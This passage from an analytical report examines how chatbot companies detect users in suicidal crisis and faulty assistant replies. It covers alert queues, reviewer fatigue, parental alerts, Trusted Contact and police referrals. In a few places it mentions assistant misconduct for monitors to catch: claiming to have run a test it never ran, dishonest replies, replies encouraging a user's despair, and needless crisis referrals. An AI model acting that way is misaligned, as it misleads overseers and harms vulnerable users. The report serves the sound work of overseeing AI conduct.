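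By 2012, counsellors reported sending emergency services in 76 of 99 calls (77%) with an attempt in progress. Practice probably improved a lot from the 18% in the first study, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The later one comes from reports that counsellors wrote themselves, and only for calls where they had recognised the danger. Calls in which a counsellor failed to notice an attempt could appear in the first study but not in the second.

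### Software that second-guesses the counsellor

Human listeners are expensive, and software could do some of their work. Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023) came close to testing whether it can in *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*. They used 5,992 conversations from SafeUT, a text counselling service based in Utah. Its counsellors, who are clinical social workers, had rated 14.7% of the conversations above low risk, and 1.95% had ended in an emergency referral.

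A language model trained on these ratings correctly identified 62% of the higher-risk conversations and 93% of the lower-risk ones. Four reviewers then reread the 65 test conversations in which one version of the model disagreed with the counsellor.

In 32 of the cases, the counsellor had rated the risk higher than the model had, and the reviewers agreed with the model's rating in 15 of those. In the other 33, the counsellor had rated the risk lower. The paper gives conflicting results for these 33. According to its table, the reviewers judged 13 to be higher risk, but according to its text they judged only 40% to be lower risk, which would make about 20 higher.

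Either way, the reviewers favoured the model's rating in roughly half of the disagreements. A supervisor who reread only the conversations that the counsellor had rated low and the model had rated high would have spent a few hours reading 33 out of about 510, and would have found 13 to 20 where the counsellor had probably underestimated the danger.

The counsellors may still have been right, because they could see a client's earlier use of the service and the reviewers may not have had that history. Nobody reread the conversations on which the model and the counsellor agreed, so any mistakes they shared went unnoticed. The model also checks only the counsellor's conclusion, so a counsellor who never asked about suicide but guessed correctly would pass.

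A chatbot company with no counsellors could adapt the method by comparing the monitor's estimate of the user's danger with the estimate implied by the assistant's reply. A person would then review the conversations where the two estimates differ most. This would find replies that offer a suicidal user tips on sleep and exercise, but not warm, attentive replies that encourage the user's despair.

### Where the comparison with chatbots fails

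Under the Lifeline's guidance, counsellors should ask people directly about suicide because they have sought help from a service that exists to prevent it. Somebody using an assistant to fix a spreadsheet has not invited that question and may not know that anyone could read the answer.

Even people who might want help from a crisis line worry about what will happen if they contact it. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults that Drapeau cites, 41% worried that using 988 would bring the police and 40% that they would have to go to hospital. Chatbot users who never asked for a crisis service may well be more alarmed by these possibilities, and some would presumably stop confiding in the assistant.

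Danger is also far more common on a crisis line than among an AI assistant's users. Crisis Text Line's *Annual Trends* for 2025 reports that a third of its conversations with boys under 14 mentioned suicide. Across all its conversations, 3% involve imminent risk, which the charity defines strictly. OpenAI uses a looser definition, explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show them. That is a twentieth of the crisis line's rate, and the gap per conversation must be wider, since most users have conversations that contain no such signs.

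Alerts would therefore be much less reliable on a chatbot, as with Cerebral's detector. About 60% of the SafeUT model's alerts matched the counsellor's rating. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a base rate of 0.15%, only 1.3% of alerts would be real.

The biggest difference is that a crisis line already has a trained person in the conversation. The counsellor can ask what the caller meant by an ambiguous message and can often reduce real danger during the call, as happened in 39.1% of the imminent-risk calls in the 2012 study. An alert on a chatbot may reach a reviewer who has never spoken to the user and has no way to reply. The results of crisis lines therefore show what good detection can achieve when a good conversation follows, and detection alone will achieve less.

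Crisis lines may lose some of this advantage. *When AI Listens First* (2026) models the queues at a helpline where an AI system is the first contact and provides emotional support as well as screening. Such a helpline would need to monitor the AI's conduct much as a chatbot company does.

The counsellor also rates the risk at the end of the conversation, at almost no extra cost, and these ratings were used as labels to train the software at Crisis Text Line and SafeUT. A chatbot company has no such ratings, so it must pay clinicians to read transcripts or rely on another model's ratings.

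Finally, a bad counsellor harms only the people who reach that counsellor. Slow review therefore suits a crisis line, which can sample calls, notice a problem weeks later and retrain one person. But every user of an assistant talks to the same model, so an update that makes it worse at handling suicidal messages makes it worse for everyone on the same day. If the company checked the assistant's conduct only every few weeks, the assistant could repeat one mistake thousands of times before anybody reviewed it.

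## Sending alerts to reviewers without wearing them out

A reviewer at a chatbot company may open a hundred conversations in a shift and find nothing wrong in most of them. Unlike supervisors on a crisis line, the reviewer doesn't already know what kind of conversation each one is. After enough false alarms, people tend to read the next alert less carefully. This alert fatigue is a serious objection to putting conduct and crisis alerts in one list, because a conduct monitor can easily raise several times as many alerts as a crisis monitor.

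### Warnings that doctors click past

Most research on alert fatigue comes from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and harmful drug interactions. Doctors can override these warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study of drug interaction warnings in which override rates ranged from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. It also describes a large academic hospital whose new system raised 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut alerts by 75% and made staff more willing to accept them.

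A high override rate doesn't prove that anyone is tired. If 92% of warnings are insignificant, a doctor who overrides 92% of them may be doing the job perfectly. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) notes that an override may reflect a duplicate message or a known exception. In a review of earlier reviews, Ray and Wilson (2026) found that the criteria for identifying alert fatigue are poorly defined.

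Better evidence would show the same people becoming less attentive as their alerts increase. The closest evidence here is a British study cited in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026). Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than 10. But the nurses rated their own vigilance, and a busy ward could cause both the extra alerts and the loss of vigilance.

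Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, compared override rates for several alert designs and found that sending different alerts to prescribers and pharmacists was the most successful. This is the closest thing to direct evidence for separate review queues, although override rates are an ambiguous measure of success. Interviews with hospital staff in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) are consistent with this finding. Staff often described fatigue when an alert had little to do with their role, or appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another purpose.

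Some alerts are badly built. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one meant to help nurses identify suicidal patients. The alert used diagnoses such as depression from the patient's general problem list instead of the reason for admission, and it gave nurses nothing to click to take action.

### People miss what they rarely see

Psychologists have found a second problem, which is that even people who are trying hard miss more targets when targets are rare. In a classic experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when a target was present half the time, and 30% when one was present only 1% of the time.

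*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of this kind from 29 publications. People could tell targets from other objects about as well as before, but they required more evidence to say a target was there. Professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the average may be somewhat exaggerated.

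Telling reviewers that crises matter most may not be enough to prevent this. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, a target's frequency affected people's searches more than the size of its reward, though larger rewards for rare targets did help.

These experiments all used images, whereas reviewers read text. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories one at a time, without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people began to include milder examples in it. A chat reviewer seldom learns what happened to the user, so a team might start calling every sad message a crisis instead of missing real ones. A company can't tell which way its own team is drifting without testing it.

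One way to test reviewers is to plant known cases among the real ones, as airport software does by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Planted cases may also improve reviewers' performance. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls on 250 screens, 10% of which contained a T. Mixing in 50 extra screens, all with a T and followed by feedback, helped students find more of the real targets without more false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

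However, when students searched for both T and O but the planted screens contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. A company that plants only explicit suicidal messages therefore shouldn't expect its reviewers to get better at noticing veiled threats, let alone an assistant's dishonest replies. A shared queue would need planted cases of every important kind.

The misses may also come from drifting attention, which Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) blame in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If so, shorter shifts might help as well.

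### Software that watches pupils

American schools monitor millions of pupils for signs of danger, and most of those pupils weren't asking for help. Programs such as Gaggle and GoGuardian Beacon scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices. Gaggle alone covers about six million pupils, according to AP News' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* (2025). Its software flags worrying text, its employees check it, and the company alerts the school if the problem might be serious. Many of its competitors seem to skip the human check. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) found that only 6 of 14 companies reported having a human review team.

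The table combines figures from AP News and from Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*.

| District | Period | Alerts | What is known about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 | Officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework |
| Vancouver, Washington | One year | Nearly 2,200 pupils flagged, about 10% of enrolment | Many were serious and many were false, but there is no count |
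| Owasso, Oklahoma | One school year | Close to 1,000, including 281 for suicide | The district doesn't measure how well the software works |
| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 | 72 led to involuntary hospitalisation |

In Lawrence, about one alert in three was worth the school's attention, even though Gaggle's employees are supposed to remove false alerts before the school sees them. Polk County has more than 100,000 pupils, so it had far fewer alerts per pupil than Vancouver. The Polk figure comes from the school safety programme, which may have counted only the alerts that reached it.

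Following up alerts can take much of a reviewer's time. In Neosho, Missouri, the director of counselling spent about a quarter of his hours on alerts and other counsellors about a third of theirs, according to Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024), which summarises a New York Times investigation. One administrator arrived at work to find 26 alerts from pupils who were researching suicide for a class. A counsellor in Vancouver received only three or four alerts a month. Vancouver's three-year contract cost about as much as one extra counsellor, which matters because more alerts are of little use to a school with nobody to follow them up.

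A false alarm can harm a pupil. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans while classmates were teasing her about her tan. Gaggle flagged it, and officers arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, she was interrogated and strip-searched, and they couldn't speak to her until the next day. In Connecticut, three police officers woke a family at midnight over a poem their daughter had written years earlier. In Vancouver, alerts may have revealed to school staff that at least six pupils were gay, transgender or questioning their gender. Durham, North Carolina, stopped using Gaggle after hearing that an alert had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family.

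The software has also helped. The New York Times' *Spying on Student Devices, Schools Aim to Intercept Self-Harm Before It Happens* describes a 16-year-old in Neosho who texted a friend one night that she planned to harm herself. The software alerted the head counsellor, who called the police, and an officer and the girl's mother found her after she had begun an attempt and got her to hospital. In a district near Seattle, a pupil who was possibly being trafficked asked for help by writing messages they knew staff would read. Officials in Lawrence say Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

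It is much harder to say whether the software saves lives overall. Neosho had averaged two pupil suicides a year, and GoGuardian credits its program with reducing the number to zero, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. But a district that averages two a year would have none in about one year in seven by chance alone. Several such years in a row would be better evidence, though a district that buys this software may well improve its counselling at the same time. AP News found no independent research showing that monitoring measurably lowers suicide rates. As an essay in Time points out, studies also have not measured how many at-risk pupils the programs miss.

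In both the Neosho and Connecticut cases, police came to the door in the middle of the night. In Baltimore, police answered GoGuardian's alerts when school staff were unavailable, according to WHYY. A company that wants trained reviewers to make these decisions has to pay them to work overnight too, or someone less suitable will decide.

*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes how Alongside, a school chatbot, reduces reviewers' load by asking the pupil whether it has understood correctly. If the pupil confirms a severe problem, the system automatically alerts school staff and directs the pupil to a hotline. If the pupil says no, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours. This keeps many false alarms out of the urgent queue without discarding them, but a pupil who is in danger and denies it could wait up to a day for a clinician to read the chat.

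### One queue for two kinds of alert

In the earlier example of Cerebral's detector at ChatGPT's base rate, a million messages produced about 3,092 crisis alerts, and 484 of them (about 16%) were real. Reviewing them all would take about 258 hours, assuming five minutes per alert.

Suppose the company adds 10,000 conduct alerts to the same list, about as many as checking every reply produced in that example. Reviewers then have 833 more hours of work. Real crises make up 484 of the 13,092 alerts, or 3.7%, so a reviewer finds one in every 27 alerts instead of one in every six or so.

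This dilution is worst with a single alarm, whose alerts don't show what kind of problem to look for. If each alert is labelled, a reviewer who opens a crisis alert still knows that about one in six of them is real, but labels alone don't shorten the queue.

How long a crisis alert waits depends on staffing and the order in which reviewers take alerts. The next table assumes the million messages arrive over one week, at a steady average rate day and night. It uses a standard queueing model in which alerts arrive at random, reviews take five minutes on average but vary in length, and any reviewer can handle any alert in their queue.

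| Reviewers on duty | Order | Average wait, crisis alerts | Average wait, conduct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two for crises, six for conduct | Separate queues | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Eight for both | Order of arrival | 1.6 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Eight for both | Crises first | 0.4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Two for both | Order of arrival | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |
| Two for both | Crises first | 11 minutes | Keeps growing |

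The same eight reviewers get to alerts sooner with one shared queue than with two separate ones, because separate queues can leave a conduct reviewer idle while crisis alerts wait for the other team. The gain is smaller at a very large company with hundreds of reviewers, where somebody on each team is nearly always free if there are enough staff overall.

If the company merges the queues and leaves only the two crisis reviewers to read every alert, about 78 alerts will arrive each hour, but the reviewers can read only 24. After eight hours, about 430 alerts will be waiting, and a new crisis alert at the back of the queue will wait about 18 hours.

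Reviewing crisis alerts first fixes this for those alerts, which then wait 11 minutes on average. It works because two reviewers can just about keep up with the crisis alerts alone. But they have time for only about one in ten of the conduct alerts, and the rest pile up unread. If there were too few reviewers even for the crisis alerts, those would pile up too, despite being reviewed first.

Putting crises first also depends on labeling them correctly. If the danger monitor misses a crisis but the conduct monitor flags the assistant's poor reply to it, the conversation joins the queue as a conduct alert. With eight reviewers, this delays the review by less than two minutes, but with two reviewers, nobody may ever read the conversation. And if some conduct cases take an hour, reviewers must be able to interrupt them when a crisis arrives.

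A better remedy is to raise fewer alerts. In the earlier example, running the conduct check only on replies to messages that the danger monitor flagged cuts conduct alerts from 10,000 to about 66 per million messages. Reviewing those alerts adds about five and a half hours of work, and all of them concern conversations that the crisis reviewers would open anyway.

### ReachOut's four levels

ReachOut, an Australian mental health service, runs a forum for people aged 14 to 25, moderated by staff and trained volunteers. In 2016 ReachOut introduced software that gives every new post one of four levels of urgency and lists the urgent ones that no moderator has answered. *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* (Milne, McCabe and Calvo, 2019) compares moderators' replies in the four years before the launch with those in the 14 months after it. Moderators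 received no training in the software until about four months after the launch.

| Level | Meaning | Median time to reply before launch | After launch | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | The author or someone they know is at risk of harm | 2 h 23 min | 47 min | 29 min |
| Red | Needs a reply as soon as possible | 2 h 10 min | 42 min | 26 min |
| Amber | Important, but can wait to see whether other members help | 2 h 9 min | 33 min | 30 min |
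| Green | Needs no moderator | 38 min | 22 min | 33 min |

The software made moderators much faster but hardly changed the share of crisis posts they answered, which was 80.6% before the launch and 81.6% after training. Before the launch, moderators were already good at recognising which posts mattered, but they took just as long to reach a crisis post as one that could wait.

The number of active moderators was the strongest predictor of a quick reply, but most of the improvement came before new volunteers joined at about the time of the training. The paper's abstract reports that the software had no significant effect on replies to crisis posts after adjusting for how busy the forum was, but its results section reports a significant effect after the same adjustment. Only 37 crisis posts appeared between launch and training, too few for much certainty. The software probably helped, since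 replies to the far more numerous red and amber posts also sped up. But any gradual improvement during the four years before the launch would make the software's effect look larger than it was.

The share of red posts that got a reply fell from 75.8% to 65.5% when the software was installed without training, then rose to 80.1% once moderators had been trained. Moderators may also come to rely on the list and stop looking elsewhere. The study can't show how often this happened because it used the software's own labels throughout, so a crisis post that the software marked green counted as green. Milne and colleagues guarded against such misses by tuning the software to accept more false alarms and by letting ordinary members add urgent posts to the list.

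ReachOut could mark a post red because its author was in distress or because its content might upset other members. It sorted posts by how soon a person needed to look at them rather than by the type of problem. The same rule would suit a shared queue for an AI assistant. A reply that encourages a user's suicidal thoughts would go to the top of the queue alongside messages from users in crisis, while a rude remark to a cheerful user could wait until the next week.

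### Who should read which alerts

The two jobs require different knowledge. A reviewer needs clinical training to judge whether a user is in danger, but must know the company's policies to judge whether a reply broke them. Some conduct faults require other skills, such as enough programming to notice that an assistant never ran a test it reported running. Psychologists would be expensive reviewers for such faults and might judge them poorly.

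As on crisis lines, danger needs attention within minutes, while most conduct faults can wait days. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) suggests that how much an alert interrupts people should depend on how critical it is. For an AI company, this would mean paging someone about a crisis and adding an assistant's rude remark to a list for later review. In the example with separate queues, the two crisis reviewers are idle for almost a quarter of their time. They could spend that time on conduct cases, which they can drop at any moment.

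Reading distressing messages for hours also strains reviewers. A reviewer who reads 96 alerts in an eight-hour shift would open about 15 real crises from the crisis queue, but only three or four from the mixed one. Mixing the alerts therefore spares each reviewer a good deal of distress, but it exposes more people to some distressing material, including policy staff who may not have expected it. It also makes crises rarer for each reviewer, and so perhaps easier to miss. Keeping the queues separate and rotating people between them would also limit each person's exposure, provided they are trained for both.

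The case for shared reviewers is strongest for replies to people in crisis. A clinician who has just read the conversation already knows how much danger the user was in. Sending it on to a policy reviewer would take another five minutes and show a very private conversation to a second stranger. The policy reviewer might also approve a reply that followed every rule but was plainly wrong for that user.

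So it makes sense to divide the work by conversation instead of by speaker. Clinically trained reviewers would take every conversation with a crisis alert and rate the user's danger and the assistant's reply separately, much as RAND's listeners did for callers and counsellors. Policy reviewers would take the remaining conduct alerts, with a button to move a conversation to the top of the clinicians' queue if they find someone in danger.

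## Acting on alerts: what chatbot companies have done and how it worked

After a monitor raises an alert, a company can do anything from changing the chatbot's next reply to calling the police. Software carries out the milder actions within seconds, while the drastic ones usually wait for a reviewer.

| Action | What triggers it | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Change the reply | The user's state, the assistant's conduct, or both | Usually nobody |
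| Move the conversation to a safer model | The user's state | The user, if they notice or ask |
| Show a helpline | The user's state | The user |
| Tell a parent or chosen contact | The user's state | That person, and sometimes the user |
| Close the account | The user breaking the rules | The user |
| Tell the police | The danger the user poses, mainly to others | The police |

Changing the reply is the only response to an alert that addresses a fault by the assistant. Brinsa explains in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that ChatGPT's parental alerts, for example, depend on signs that a teenager might come to harm, not on the quality of the answers. Parents will hear about a dangerous answer only if the teenager's own messages were worrying enough to trigger an alert.

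### Changing the reply or the model

A conduct monitor can block a bad reply before the user sees it, and a danger monitor can prompt the assistant to take a message seriously, as MindGuard did.

In September 2025, OpenAI began moving sensitive parts of conversations to models that it considered safer. If someone chatting with GPT-4o, an older model, showed signs of acute distress, a newer model would write the next reply. The user's state triggers the switch, but its purpose is to prevent a fault by the assistant. A company can set a low threshold for switching, since a false alarm does little more than change the tone of the conversation.

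Some users strongly objected to the change of tone. They complained that OpenAI was switching models without telling them, and the company replied that it switched one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the model if asked. People attached to one model's manner may be the most likely to trigger the switch, and they could feel rejected just when they have confided something.

It's hard to say how well rerouting works. OpenAI estimated that inadequate replies about suicide and self-harm fell by 65%, but it had also updated the model itself, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of rerouting.

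### Showing a helpline

A helpline can appear in the assistant's reply or in a banner outside it. The banner is safer because it doesn't depend on the assistant's judgement. Slingshot's classifier displays a banner, and so does a classifier that Anthropic added to Claude in 2025.

The best outside figures on how often chatbots include helplines in their replies come from *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment published in October by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media. The product of the same name, which OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026, adds protections to accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to users aged 13 to 17. Testers sent the same 390 mental health prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after the launch. Three child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, meaning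 a helpline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical service.

| Topic of the prompt | Replies naming a helpline, before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| All prompts that warranted a resource | 33% | 23% |

The fall for depression is too big to be chance, but the new teen mode may not have caused it. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. ChatGPT also seems to have detected most signs of trouble. The share of replies that offered any resource fell only from 77% to 74%, and the share that encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. For a depressed teenager who isn't suicidal, a parent and a doctor may well be more useful than a crisis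 line. Leaving a helpline out of nearly a quarter of the replies about suicide and self-harm is much harder to defend.

ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which warranted one. A single unneeded referral does no harm, but teenagers who get one every time may have stopped reading them by the time they need help.

The change that mattered most for a monitor was that ChatGPT mostly stopped asking questions. Before the launch, almost every reply to a prompt that warranted a resource included a question, often about whether the user was safe at that moment. Afterwards, only 13% did. Crisis counsellors ask such questions to learn how urgent a case is, and a danger monitor could use the answers too. If the assistant never asks, the monitor has to judge an ambiguous message without that information. A reviewer who scored only the assistant's replies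 might miss this loss, since many of the new replies were clinically sound.

### Trusted Contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 7, 2026) describes a feature that lets adults ask ChatGPT to alert someone they know.

1. The user opens the settings and nominates one adult, such as a friend or relative.
2. That person receives an invitation and has a week to accept it. Nothing is active until they do.
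3. Automated monitoring looks for conversations in which the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. When it finds one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
5. A small team of trained reviewers reads the conversation, aiming to finish in under an hour.
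6. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text or app. It gives the general reason and asks them to check in, without any quotations or transcript.

Either person can end the arrangement at any time. Only the user's state triggers a message, so a terrible reply from ChatGPT wouldn't by itself cause one.

Alerts sent to police or parents may go to the wrong person. The design handles this problem sensibly by having users choose someone they trust in advance, presumably while they are thinking clearly. The contact also learns very little, so a false alarm leads to a slightly awkward phone call rather than exposing the user's private conversation, as a transcript would.

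Telling the user before the review is honest, but it could affect what the reviewer reads, because a user who doesn't want a sister to know may write that it was all a joke. In one of the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, a tester using an account registered to a 13-year-old described days without sleep and hearing voices, then told ChatGPT to forget it because it was a joke. ChatGPT recommended talking to an adult but removed the disclosures from its memory, so a monitor that relied on the same memory would have lost its evidence.

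An hour is slow for someone in immediate danger, even though it is quick for a company with a billion users. Specialists at Cerebral typically triaged a flagged message within 13 minutes. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* warns that the feature is not an emergency service and that the contact may not be available straight away.

The bigger limitation is that people have to find it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) reports that the reporter, her editor and several other users had never received any notice of it. ChatGPT didn't mention the feature when a colleague signed up for a new account. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT at first replied, "Maybe you're thinking of another app". OpenAI told NPR that the feature didn't yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT may suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts.

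OpenAI described adoption as good but gave no number. If one user in 50 had an active contact (an assumed figure), and people in danger were as likely as anyone else to have one, even a perfect detector could alert a contact for only 2% of them. Doubling sign-ups would allow alerts for more people in danger than any plausible improvement in the detector would.

Offering the feature only once someone is in crisis may be too late. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, which is a poor state of mind for nominating a friend. But people in peer support groups run by another psychologist, Ursula Whiteside, had asked for an option like this that they could set up in advance. These are good reasons to offer it to everyone at sign-up, as a doctor's office asks for an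 emergency contact.

### Two tests of parental alerts

Since September 2025, OpenAI has sent alerts to parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's. The alerts originally covered suicide, self-harm and violence, and OpenAI added eating disorders on September 10, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), trained reviewers check a case before an alert goes out, and the company shares only what parents or emergency responders need to know. In an early test, Common Sense Media found that alerts often took more than 24 hours to arrive.

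The Youth AI Safety Institute tested the alerts in two ways. In the first, testers opened more than a dozen free accounts with no history, registered them to teenagers and linked each to a parent account. They played four characters, two suicidal or self-harming and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all were explicit about these problems from the first few exchanges. No parent account received an alert.

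The institute's other evidence came from a long series of mental health prompts that it was running anyway, which triggered four alerts to parent accounts. Press reports gave a different number. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), for instance, counted only alerts for the account that the institute used after the launch. The figures of none, two and four are all correct, but they cover different accounts.

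A second group, the Center for Countering Digital Harm (CCDH), which was called the Center for Countering Digital Hate until this year, ran its own test. Its researchers created four accounts registered to 13-year-olds, one each in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada, linked each to a parent account, and waited at least a day. Between October 13 and 16, they asked the same 30 questions from each account about eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm, according to Brinsa, starting a new conversation for each question.

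| Test | Teen accounts | What the testers sent | Alerts to parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute, before the launch | One, paid | 990 prompts, 541 of which warranted a crisis resource | 2, arriving three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| Institute, after the launch | One, paid | 450 prompts, 251 of which warranted a crisis resource | 2, each within an hour of testing on that topic |
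| Institute, new accounts | More than a dozen, free | Explicit conversations of up to an hour | None |
| CCDH, October | Four, free | 120 questions, many with follow-ups | 3, to two of the four parents |

None of these rows gives a sensitivity. For CCDH's test, it makes more sense to count children than prompts, because a parent who has had one alert about suicide doesn't need another for every worrying prompt. The test produced two alerts for 251 such prompts, which is under 1%, but the alerts reached two of the four parents, both within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports CCDH's own summary that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. That summary is probably based on a count of conversations, which makes the system look worse than it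 was, although missing half the children is still bad.

OpenAI replied to the institute that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched. It also said that linking two accounts can take several hours because it has to check that the adult is the parent. Once accounts are linked, it has committed to sending alerts within an hour. The linking delay could explain some of the missing alerts, but not all of them, since the institute had linked some of its new accounts for more than three hours, and CCDH's American and Canadian accounts had been linked for at least a day. CCDH kept checking those two parents' inboxes for at least five days after the test ended.

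Another explanation, from the institute, is that alerts depend on weeks of sensitive conversations and not on how serious any one message is. Its own dates don't fit this very well. It began its post-launch testing on August 25, on a different account from the one used before, and the suicide alert is dated August 28. Two of CCDH's accounts also triggered alerts only a few days into testing. Some history may help, but weeks of it can't be required unless OpenAI changed the system between the two tests.

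Reviewers might also have read some of the conversations and decided against an alert. The accounts were tests, and a new account that opens with a scripted crisis looks like one. One of the institute's characters, a suicidal 14-year-old called Amara, lives with an abusive father and writes that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. A reviewer who believed her would have had equally good reasons to avoid emailing him and to find her some other help. The institute counted every missing alert as a failure, including hers. Parental alerts don't let teenagers choose their own contact, and some teenagers are in danger from the person who would receive the alert.

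The alerts that did arrive contained little information. Those the institute received after the launch omitted the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether the danger was current or had already passed. Including the time would reveal almost nothing private. By comparison, the institute says that AI mental health apps made for teenagers responded to similar disclosures with a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

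### Closing the account

Companies mostly close accounts when users break the rules, which makes more sense for a fraudster than for someone in distress. Closing an account stops the person from using the chatbot as a tool, but it also cuts them off from its helpline messages, and the company can no longer see what they do next.

OpenAI seems to use a milder version for teenagers. During CCDH's follow-up questions, the Irish parent received a second alert saying that OpenAI would temporarily pause the child's account. With an alert, at least an adult knows about the problem when the conversation stops. In 2025 Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive chats, but instructed them not to do so when the user might be about to harm themselves or someone else.

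### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated tools flagged the shooter's account for conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to tell the police, the Wall Street Journal reported after the shooting. OpenAI decided that the conversations didn't show a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone, which was its test for a referral. It banned the account and told nobody outside the company. The shooter then opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police named the shooter.

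The monitor worked, and its alert reached people who took it seriously. A more accurate detector would not have changed the outcome, because OpenAI's rule for acting on an alert was too strict for this case. The ban may even have made things worse, since OpenAI could no longer monitor a user it had reason to worry about.

Later that month, OpenAI told the Canadian government it had loosened the rule. A user no longer had to mention a target, a means and a time before the company would consider a referral. OpenAI said it would have reported the account under the new rule. It also promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. In April, Sam Altman apologised to the town.

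The threshold formula helps show why the old rule was too strict. The earlier example assumed that a needless police visit does 200 units of harm and that a justified one does 50 units of good for a user in danger, which put the threshold at 80%. If we also assume that preventing a mass shooting does 20,000 units of good, the threshold falls to 200 ÷ 20,200, or about 1%. Very few people who are planning an attack will give a chatbot the full details, so a rule that requires those details will miss most of the cases it is meant to catch.

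At a threshold of 1%, though, as many as 99 in 100 of the weakest referrals would concern people who would never have hurt anyone. This is tolerable only if the police start with something much gentler than a raid, such as checking what they already know. In Tumbler Ridge, officers had visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized firearms there and later returned them. Neither the police nor OpenAI knew about both the guns and the shooter's conversations. Either fact alone is fairly weak evidence, but together they might have justified a visit.

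The case is also easier to judge in hindsight. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other accounts it banned that June for similar conversations, but presumably almost none of their owners went on to harm anyone. The employees who argued against a referral may have been applying a rule that was right in most of the cases they saw.

### Referrals to the police since then

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo noted that this figure came without a baseline. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September, so OpenAI made about one referral for every five million of them. That doesn't sound like mass surveillance, but outsiders can't tell from the rate whether the referrals were justified. They would also need to know how many led police to a real threat and how many led them to question someone harmless, such as a novelist.

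Tech Times UK reported that police were alerted to alleged threats in a case involving Anthropic's Claude.

The usual objection to these reports is that people will stop confiding in an assistant that might call the police. Crisis lines already have this problem. It would most hurt users who are frightened by their own violent thoughts and want help resisting them. A company would not see this harm in its statistics, because people who leave or keep quiet trigger no alerts.

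Some critics object on principle to a private company reading conversations and passing them to the state without a judge's involvement. The worry is reasonable, especially where the police are a danger to the person reported, and a rule written for Canada may be a bad one elsewhere. The objection is stronger against routine or automatic referrals than against a case like Tumbler Ridge, where a dozen people had already read the conversations and did not all agree that they were harmless.

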